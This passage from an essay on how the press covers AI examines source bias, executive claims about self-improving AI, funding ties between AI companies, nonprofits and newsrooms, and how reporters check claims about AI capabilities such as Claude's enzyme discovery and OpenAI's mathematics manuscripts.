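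| Who the article cites | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs | Neither dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71.2% | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46.1% | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| No invested source | 41 | 12.2% | 70.7% | 17.1% |

Benefits dominated 37 of the 52 articles that cited only invested sources, 53 of the 115 that cited both invested and other sources, and 5 of the 41 that cited no invested sources. Invested sources appeared in 167 of the 208 articles, or four out of five, and a quarter of all the articles cited nobody else.

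The differences are large, but they don't prove that the sources caused the framing. A reporter writing about a new product calls the people who made it, and a reporter writing about biased hiring software calls people who study bias. In both cases the subject came first, and it would have made the first story more positive than the second regardless of who was quoted. Framing also varied by newspaper, which the table doesn't hold constant. Benefits dominated 58% of the articles in the *Journal*, compared with 38% in the *Times* and 29% in the *Post*. The last row also includes articles that cited no one. Some of the texts that Vicsek and her colleagues quote are opinion pieces, such as a *Post* article by the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and critics writing under their own names have less need to cite anyone. To isolate the effect of the source, a researcher would need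 stories on the same subject, from the same paper, that differed only in who was quoted.

Some of the study's other results suggest that journalists keep a good deal of control over a story even when they cite only invested sources. Of the 52 articles that did so, 11 still focused mainly on AI's drawbacks. Vicsek and her colleagues read these 11 closely and found that the journalists had voiced their own criticism. This happened in 38% of the articles with only invested sources in *The New York Times* but only 7% of those in *The Wall Street Journal*.

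The "invested" category also includes university scientists describing systems from their own laboratories, and the study found them noticeably positive about their own work. Benefits dominated 51% of the articles that cited someone from a company and 43% of those that cited an independent expert, though many articles cited both. For politicians and officials, the figure was 14%. Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which stressed drawbacks. Replacing an executive with a professor may therefore change a story less than a reporter expects, particularly if the professor built the system.

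None of this amounted to hype as Vicsek and colleagues use the word. Most of the articles contained no extravagant language. When it appeared, it was usually in a sentence or two connected to someone from the industry who was helping to develop the product. Statements that AI had disappointed earlier hopes were more common. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and the few articles that used it tended to be critical of the idea. However, articles that cited only invested sources were almost four times as likely to predict a better future as articles that cited only people without a stake.

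In these three papers, stories that relied on developers differed from others mainly in emphasis, with more about what worked and less about what didn't. That is a milder effect than critics of the press usually describe. But the stories are from before ChatGPT, when few executives were giving interviews about imminent superintelligence, so the result may not hold for 2026.

### "CEO said a thing"

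Karl Bode, who entered journalism as a telecommunications reporter, gives the angriest account of the problem in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*. He uses the phrase for stories that repeat a business leader's claims with no context, correction or challenge. His mock rules for writing them are never to dispute what the executive said, mention earlier claims that turned out false, call an independent expert (which would slow publication), or return to the subject to tell readers whether the claim came true.

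Bode's examples are mostly headlines. In one, from TechRadar, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts "Artificial Superintelligence (AGI)" within the year. The phrase conflates two levels of ability that researchers distinguish. Bode also complains that outlets reported Elon Musk's offer to help pay airport security staff without mentioning his earlier promises, such as a pledge to supply hospitals with ventilators during the pandemic.

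A list of bad headlines can't show how common the practice is, and an article may challenge a claim even if its headline doesn't. Bode thinks the practice is everywhere but considers *Business Insider*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* the worst offenders. Vicsek and her colleagues studied none of those three, so both could be right about the outlets they looked at.

A better documented case is the interview about AI that the CBS program *60 Minutes* held with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in April 2023. The presenter, Scott Pelley, told viewers that a Google program had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that Google's own public documents listed Bengali text in the training material. Loewinger uses the episode as an example of the uncritical founder interview. I would add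 that Pelley made the claim in his own voice, so viewers could not see that it needed a source. Quoting an executive would have been better.

Defenders of executive quotes have two good arguments. The first is that the forecasts are themselves news. If the head of a company that is spending billions on AI expects it to replace accountants, accountants have a reason to know, because he can help bring that about. The second is that executives have seen systems that nobody outside their companies has. Julia Angwin, the founder of the news organization Proof News, told Loewinger that journalists should assess the present and the recent past rather than "call the future." She said a *Wired* reporter had answered her skepticism by arguing that the technology would improve and prove her wrong.

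Events since 2024 have strengthened the case for listening to insiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, a writer who expects AI to be extremely dangerous, points out that this matches what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about themselves. An editor who held those claims until someone had checked them would have been late with an important story.

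The assessment also shows how hard it is to check claims about AI systems. An outside organization needed special access, and even then could not publish most of its best evidence. A reporter can still quote an executive describing an unreleased system that no outsider has seen, but should tell readers that no one outside the company has been able to confirm the description.

### One laboratory, two accounts of its progress

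In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind gave two descriptions of its own research that are hard to reconcile. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole research and development process rather than single steps. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. The technology site Decrypt reported at the time that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

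On November 29 the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was appointed to lead DeepMind in August. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Other outlets worded the claim differently. In Taiwan, 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, wrote that the recent gains were related to progress in self-improvement. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, wrote that self-improvement had "powered" them, and the full headline said it "drove" the run of releases. Readers of these versions would have come away with different beliefs about how much self-improvement mattered, because something related to a result may have contributed very little to it, while something that drove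 the result was the main cause.

The October finding and the November remark can both be true, depending on what "recursive self-improvement" means. If it means any help that AI gives the people building the next model, such as writing code or analyzing test results, DeepMind was plainly doing it in October, as its safety report says. If it means a cycle in which each improved model speeds up the next round of research, the report found no significant sign of it. Faisal notes that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of saying the process runs on its own, and 羅 reports that Kavukcuoglu insisted human oversight would not disappear completely.

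The two statements were also about different things. The interview dealt partly with the pace of releases, since Google had put out four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Those models offer different trade-offs between speed, cost and depth of reasoning. A company can release four such versions in five weeks without its research speeding up. Something may also have changed after October, though only a few weeks had passed.

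These explanations leave one disagreement unresolved. Argon was among the four models, and in October the company had attributed its performance to computing power and investment. A reporter with the safety report at hand could have asked Kavukcuoglu what had changed and how much longer Gemini 4 would have taken without AI's help.

Both statements served the company. A safety report that found rapid acceleration could have led to demands for stronger safeguards, while an interview in a financial newspaper is a good chance to sound ahead of competitors. These motives are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show which statement was closer to the truth.

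Some independent evidence was available by then. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which AI agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, suggests a real acceleration. Neither group studied DeepMind, but Epoch AI tested whether AI could complete a research project alone, while METR examined whether a company full of human researchers was moving faster with AI's help. A reporter could have used the two findings to explain why a laboratory might give two answers.

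### Handing decisions to AI

The DeepMind case depended on one executive's words, but an Axios story published on November 25, 2026 drew on anonymous sources, rival executives and old interviews for a claim about what another executive believed. In that story, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus on this. Critics, she wrote, saw a slippery slope toward "forfeiting free will". The headline on the page was stronger than the story's title: "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". It dropped the word "some" and made the critics' description of where the idea might lead the subject of the dispute.

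Mills supported the story with public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave dates and links for them. They are rather different kinds of remark:

- In a February 2026 interview with *The New York Times*, he said that "we really want" to hand AI the decisions in cases where lives or safety are at stake. This is close to a recommendation, for a limited set of decisions.
- That month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. This one is conditional.
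- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. A person can predict something without wanting it.
- In a 2024 essay, he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, as one possibility among others.

Mills also quoted him as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. Together, the remarks show that he is willing to delegate some kinds of decisions to machines, possibly important ones, but not that he wants people to surrender their free will. The story never quotes him saying he wants that.

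The executives on the opposing side also had a stake, since Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, run competing laboratories. Both had spoken publicly for human control, but neither had named Anthropic, as Mills acknowledged. The story itself connected their statements to Amodei.

Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest otherwise (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, *Newsweek*). He argued that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios promptly ran his reply in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), which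 also quoted his charge that rivals were engaged in "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". The article reported that Anthropic had gone public the week before and that its shares had fallen below their first-day price that Wednesday. Those facts help readers weigh a chief executive's public statement. A later version of the story, reposted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), added his complaint that no careful reader of his work could have drawn Axios's conclusion.

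An Axios spokesperson told *Newsweek* that the outlet stood by the report, that it "speaks for itself", and that Axios had covered Anthropic's response at length. But the original story gave that response only one sentence. The follow-up corrected the emphasis by giving Amodei much more room, but some readers of the first story won't see it.

His denial was also incomplete. He referred to his earlier essays and interviews in general terms, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. He also spoke for himself, whereas the most original part of the Axios report was about his employees. His answer does not show whether such a view is common among them, and readers could not tell how many people "some employees" meant.

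The clash was narrower than the headline suggested. Altman had told a conference that month that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea", and Amodei said he opposed letting AI govern. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Suleyman of Microsoft had sided with Amodei's criticism of his rivals' slogans. The unresolved question is which decisions people should delegate to AI and under what supervision, and a reporter could have asked each executive to list them.

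### Before printing the quote

Most of the trouble in these cases was avoidable with checks that take from a few minutes to an afternoon.

- Read or listen to the whole answer, including the question that prompted it. Suleyman's examples were tasks and Amodei's were particular kinds of decision, and short quotations lost both.
- Ask what the key term means to the speaker. "Recursive self-improvement" can describe a programmer's assistant or a runaway cycle, and only the executive can say which one he had in mind.
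- Search the company's own documents. Google's papers contradicted the Bengali claim on *60 Minutes*, and its October safety report complicated the November interview. Lobbying records belong here too. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that he wanted to work with government to prevent harm, and a month later *Time* revealed that OpenAI had secretly lobbied the European Union for lighter rules, as Loewinger recounts.
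- Name the speaker's stake in the sentence that introduces the quote. This applies equally to a critic who runs a competing company, and to a professor describing his own invention.
- Call someone who knows the subject and has nothing to gain. If no outsider has seen the system, say that in the story.
- Look up the speaker's earlier predictions and how they turned out.
- Print the date on which the executive made the forecast and the date by which it should have come true, and put the second one in the newsroom calendar. For Suleyman's prediction, the first entry would be February 2027.
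- Compare the headline with the quote after the editor has finished with it. If a qualifying word such as "some" or "might" has gone missing, put it back.

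## Who pays for AI journalism

Many publishers that report on OpenAI, Google and Meta also sell them articles, and some are suing an AI company. Other outlets host reporters paid by a nonprofit funded by donors worried about advanced AI. These ties could affect which stories an outlet runs and how it tells them, but there is very little evidence on whether they do.

### Licensing deals

AI companies pay publishers for permission to train models on their archives or to use current reporting in a chatbot's answers. The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, sells to several of them. OpenAI licensed AP's archive in 2023, and in January 2025 Google said AP would supply a live feed for Gemini. In May 2026, OpenAI also agreed to take AP's vote counts for US elections through 2028, according to AP's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026).

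Anthropic took longer to pay publishers. In August 2026, media executives said the company believed its use of publishers' content already counted as fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows limited use of copyrighted work without permission. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that the company then paid AP for polling data on the night of the November midterms. Ehsan relies on an Adweek report that cited two unnamed people, and neither company commented on the record.

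Publishers rarely reveal what they earn from these deals. Tobitt (2026) gives sums for a few of them in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, a running list in the trade publication Press Gazette. Davies (2026) reported on November 30, in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, that the publisher of *The New Yorker* and *Wired* has a multi-year agreement with Meta. Apple's offer to publishers would bring their journalism to users of its Siri assistant, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

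| Publisher | AI company | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year |
| Bennett, Coleman and Co. (*The Times of India*) | OpenAI | About $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million a year |
| Condé Nast | Meta | Multi-year |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | Election-night polling data; price and length undisclosed |
| More than 20 news organizations | Apple | Use in Siri; price undisclosed |

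News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, reported quarterly revenue of $2.28 billion in November 2026. Meta's $50 million a year, spread evenly, would be $12.5 million a quarter, or about half a percent of that revenue. It could be a larger share of News Corp's quarterly net income, which was $215 million, because a license costs little to fulfill and most of the fee can become profit. Losing such a deal would hurt a small publisher more if the deal made up a larger share of its income.

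Editors may cover a company less critically if it pays them, even if nobody tells them to. Publishers also have little bargaining power. Madhav Chinnappa told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a handful more. A publisher that loses such a deal can't easily replace it, and its competitors may want its place.

Publishers reply that their newsrooms are independent of their business departments. Their lawsuits give this some support, since publishers that take money from one AI company still sue others. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and later licensed its work to Amazon, a pattern the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) describes as suing one company and signing with another. CNN is suing Perplexity, an AI search company, and has signed with Google. But these cases don't show how an outlet covers the company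 that is paying it.

### Publishers in court

The *Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build their AI products. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling on central questions without a trial. The *Times* argued that the companies had copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes for it, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI answered that training on publicly available work is lawful, that copyright doesn't protect facts, and that ChatGPT's answers don't replace the newspaper. The Justice Department backed OpenAI.

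The strongest figures from OpenAI and the publishers measure different things, so neither is decisive on its own. OpenAI found 24 word-for-word reproductions in ChatGPT's output across 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken as input, PPC Land reported. Both figures can be correct, and the legal dispute is partly about which of them matters.

In October the news organizations asked the judge to reject the fair-use defense, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reported. OpenAI responded on October 30 by publishing excerpts from 20 supporting briefs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the selection mentioned no brief on the publishers' side. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which thinks the training is probably fair use but that fetching web pages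 and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. Stein had not ruled by November 2.

The number of publishers suing AI companies has grown quickly. Jason Pramas's Boston nonprofit joined 59 other publishers in suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Together they control more than 500 outlets, according to Pramas (2026), *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI*. Canadian publishers are suing Anthropic.

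The *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI gives the paper a financial interest in how it covers the company. The *Times* would benefit if judges and the public came to see OpenAI as a company that takes what it wants, and articles about the company's other faults could contribute to that impression. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the paper of turning its news coverage into a platform for its legal arguments and of barely reporting two rulings in June 2025 that favored AI companies. OpenAI names other outlets that covered the rulings fully, including *The Wall Street Journal*, but doesn't count the *Times*'s own articles on them, which anyone with access to the paper's archive could do.

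OpenAI says the publishers' lawyers also cited a study without disclosing that they had funded it, and that they withdrew it in October 2026 after the court granted OpenAI's motion.

### What outlets tell readers

The *Times* discloses its lawsuit against OpenAI in stories about the company, often in brackets in the middle of the article. OpenAI accepts that disclosures are common but objects to their prominence. Its complaint is weak because a reader who stops halfway through still learns about the conflict, and the bracketed sentence usually includes OpenAI's denial.

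Axios puts its disclosure at the end. Its September story about the lawsuit mentioned a "content licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI", focused mostly on expanding local coverage. The disclosure in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) was much clearer and, unlike the earlier one, made plain that money was going to the newsroom. In it, Axios disclosed that OpenAI could use part of the Axios archive, was helping to fund the outlet's launch in several cities, and supplied it with AI tools.

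Stories about OpenAI's competitors need the same disclosure. Altman, whose company pays Axios, was one of the rival executives in the Axios story on handing decisions to AI. Outlets that republish news agency stories can also trim them, so a newspaper short of space may cut a disclosure that AP puts in the last paragraph.

There seems to be no published count of how often outlets disclose their AI deals or lawsuits, so it's unclear whether these examples are typical.

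### Grants from an AI company

OpenAI also gives money to journalism without buying articles. In July 2026 it promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its products, to the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms. The first round, in 2023, led to grants for 31 newsrooms. In September OpenAI pledged $10 million more to fellowships run by the Lenfest Institute, half of it in product credits, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That month it also announced work with two journalism schools, at the City University of New York and Northwestern (OpenAI, 2026).

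A local newsroom that builds its archive search or translation system on free credits has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier, and it may have to pay full price when the credits run out. Students who learn journalism on one company's tools may also come to see that company as part of the profession rather than as something to report on. Tom Rubin, who runs OpenAI's content partnerships, told Axios that the company sees these partnerships as part of its mission and not as a commercial necessity. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to accept the editorial independence of the newsrooms it supports. That rule protects individual stories, but it can't make a newsroom less dependent on the software.

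### Foundations that pay reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is the most controversial of the nonprofits that fund AI reporting. Its fellows train for three months and then work for nine months in newsrooms that have included CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*. Salaries run from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows, according to its *Fellowship* page. At several outlets, fellows work under the host's editors like any junior reporter.

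The Tarbell Center gets most of its money from one donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million received since 2022. Of that, $23.1 million (89%) came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, gave $2.1 million, and the institute itself gave $150,000. civictech.guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists a foundation named after Robert and Virginia Shiller as a donor.

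In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticized it. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, which covered the Future of Life Institute among other groups. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who was paying the reporter. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment, so the account of the complaint rests on Semafor's reporting. The disclosure is public, and the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also describes it.

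OpenAI was right that NBC should have told readers that a group involved in the story helped fund the reporter's employer. The $150,000 was only 0.6% of Tarbell's recorded income, but it was enough to require a sentence of disclosure. As Tani describes it, though, OpenAI's complaint was about the payment and not the reporting, and an undisclosed donor doesn't make a story false. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings.

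Crosson says that fellows and their host newsrooms have complete autonomy, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. The center says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Coefficient Giving also denies having any part in coverage decisions. Its spokesperson, Naina Bajekal, was previously executive editor of *Time*, which has hosted four fellows.

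These rules address the charge that donors dictate stories, but not the stronger objection that donors can change coverage by choosing which reporting jobs to fund. A newsroom that gets a free reporter to cover AI will publish more about AI than it otherwise would, even if that reporter is scrupulously fair. Tarbell intends this effect, and argues in its appeal to donors on Manifund that struggling newsrooms will leave important AI stories unreported without outside money. People who think AI gets too little scrutiny will welcome the extra stories, while those who think the danger is exaggerated will see a donor buying attention for its cause.

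Tani found that fellows had produced scoops, including stories favorable to AI and stories critical of OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think carefully before hosting reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. He disclosed that his own outlet had briefly taken on a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of that person's work. He also asked a leading media ethics expert for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organizations involved and declined.

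In October 2026, Tarbell promised to give newsrooms and other media projects at least $10 million in grants by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The money can pay for new reporting teams as well as single series, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). Tarbell also publishes Transformer, an outlet whose *Editorial standards and ethics* page names Coefficient Giving as the main funder and says the outlet is editorially independent.

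The Pulitzer Center, a separate nonprofit, is giving nine journalists from five continents up to $25,000 each in 2026–27, along with training and mentoring, to investigate data centers, surveillance and the models that governments use to make decisions. Its announcement, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, accuses Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories of inevitability and extinction.

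This funder therefore also has a point of view, which differs from that of Tarbell's main donors. Each fellow must also write an "impact plan" identifying who could use the findings, from affected communities to policymakers. A skeptical editor might worry that planning for impact before finishing the investigation will encourage reporters to look for someone to blame. Flora Pereira, the center's chief impact officer, says the plans will help the findings reach people who need them.

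### Paid creators

Independent creators often sell their own advertising while covering the companies that might buy it. Tani notes that podcast hosts can charge more for advertisements they read aloud because listeners trust them. Both sides of the AI debate want that trust. The Future of Life Institute has a grant program for creators who make content about AI and its risks, and AI companies pay influencers to promote their products.

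Tarbell's first institutional grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make for NPR, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. NPR will receive a separate $250,000. Roose was already covering AI risk before the grant, and wrote the *Times* report on the 2023 extinction statement.

Viewers may mistake a creator's paid message for a friend's opinion. American consumer-protection rules require creators to disclose payment for promoting a product, but the rules may not cover a video arguing that AI could end humanity or that regulation would let China win, since it may not be selling any product. Creators who work alone also have no editor to insist on disclosure, as NBC eventually did. Defenders of such funding can reasonably answer that a paid creator may be sincere and correct, but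 viewers still need to know who paid.

### Does the money change the coverage?

No published study appears to have tested whether licensing deals, lawsuits or grants change how outlets cover AI. The evidence consists of individual cases and what each side says about its own independence.

Researchers could test whether these deals affect coverage by comparing an outlet's stories about OpenAI before and after it signed one, and doing the same over the same period for similar outlets that never signed. If coverage became friendlier only at the outlets that signed, the deal would be a plausible cause. Coverage of Anthropic would be a useful check, since the company reportedly paid no news publisher until November 2026. A change in an outlet's general attitude toward AI should affect its stories about both companies, while a payment from OpenAI should mainly affect those about OpenAI.

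Testing Tarbell's influence would be harder. A researcher could compare fellows' stories with their colleagues' stories about the same events, but people who apply for an AI fellowship probably already care more about AI than their colleagues do. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would help with that problem. Neither method would detect stories that editors rejected before anyone wrote them, so researchers would also need to interview reporters about those.

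## Reporting what an AI system can do

Readers can judge a claim about what an AI system already does if the story describes the evidence, regardless of who paid for the story. That evidence includes the task someone set, what the system produced, and how someone decided whether it was good enough. Misleading stories usually leave out part of this. Garance Burke, who worked on the AI chapter of the Associated Press's *Stylebook*, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask basic questions, such as whether a system works and how well, and shouldn't assume that the technology is too hard for them to understand.

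### Six things to find out

- What the task was. Proving a new theorem, finding somebody else's proof and making partial progress are different achievements, and people use the word "solve" for all of them.
- How much people helped. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude had designed protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen protein. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, the company gave Claude a prompt of roughly 16,000 words, established design tools, and up to 12,500 hours of computing on a high-end chip. That much computing would keep a single chip busy for 17 months. The result doesn't show what Claude would do with a one-line request.
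- How many attempts the system made. If a model succeeds one time in five and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. "20%" and "89%" both describe this model accurately.
- Who verified the result. The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that supposedly scored between 0.76 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A 2021 investigation of nearly 30,000 hospital patients put the score at 0.63, as CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI* recounts.
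- What people already knew. A correct answer may be decades old.
- Whether the public can use the system. Outsiders can check what an unreleased model produced, but they can't run it again to see how often it fails.

### Ten problems that other people had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, tracks on a website. On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Bubeck put "solved" in quotation marks himself and was praising the model's ability to search old papers. Mark Sellke, another mathematician, then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described the same ten as "previously unsolved" problems to which GPT-5 had "found solutions". eWeek's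 *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces the sequence.

Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he hasn't seen a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted their mistake, according to The Decoder. A journalist could have prevented the story by asking Bloom what "open" meant.

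Bloom's correction also changed as outlets repeated it. eWeek quoted him as calling the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", while The Decoder quoted him as calling it "a dramatic misinterpretation". In the first version he accuses OpenAI's staff of misleading people, and in the second he suggests that they misunderstood something. eWeek's longer quotation is probably the accurate one.

GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding published solutions that a specialist in these problems had missed. Such solutions can be hard to find because mathematicians working on the same problem may use different terms and publish in scattered places. The Decoder thought the row was overshadowing the model's usefulness.

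### An enzyme system with an unknown job

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system associated with an array of repeated DNA. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats. The comparison made the announcement sound momentous, but nobody knew what the new system did.

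About 950 agents searched more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). They identified 3,500 candidate systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Biologists already knew the enzyme at the center of the find. The agents flagged a repeating pattern around it that Anthropic said nobody had catalogued, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

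Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction". Like "recursive self-improvement" in Google DeepMind's accounts of its own research, this phrase can cover a wide range of meanings. Reporters could have asked who chose the family of enzymes, who wrote the agents' instructions, and who picked the final candidates. Anthropic did disclose in the announcement that human scientists did all the laboratory work, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes that sentence.

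Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the same thing. The team had been studying these structures since 2022 but had not published its research, which it had shared with Claude while using it as an assistant. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN it was "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

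Headlines about a fight over credit tend to merge three separate disputes. Dated laboratory records could show whether Mestre's team found the pattern first. Training and access records could show whether anything from his conversations reached Anthropic's project. The agents' instructions could show how much people steered them. Anthropic could be wrong about one of these and right about the others. The pattern could also have been uncatalogued even though a team in Copenhagen knew about it, since the team hadn't published.

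Other biologists thought the find was too small to deserve the attention. Lucas Harrington wrote that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. *MIT Technology Review*, though, considered it legitimate scientific work to narrow 200,000 candidates to a few, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. The magazine argued that once people ask whether Claude "itself" made a discovery, the only possible answers are "breakthrough or bust" (Newsroom America). A reporter can avoid that choice by describing which steps the agents did and which the humans did.

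Some newsrooms were more careful than the company. Reuters wrote that Claude had "helped" discover the system, in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). Constantin (2026) put the main limitation in the headline on the first day, in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*.

Other coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It’s Made Its First Discovery* (2026), an item in a digest of other outlets' stories, credited the AI with the discovery, although its summary began with biologists who "had used artificial intelligence". *Smithsonian* published *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) on September 29, two days after the *Times* published Mestre's doubts. The headline attributed the claim to Anthropic,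 but the subheading still stated the disputed part as fact, saying that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

### 722 manuscripts, 372 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

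OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, within a day. That figure isn't the model's error rate, because nobody could have read the rest in that time. The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake. A story could fairly report that the company had corrected itself quickly and that nobody yet knew how many errors remained.

When OpenAI released 722 AI math manuscripts, it warned in its notes that results without a formal proof might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. In November the Xena Project, which promotes this kind of mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with checkable code. That is roughly 325 papers, so people have to check the other 400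 or so by reading them.

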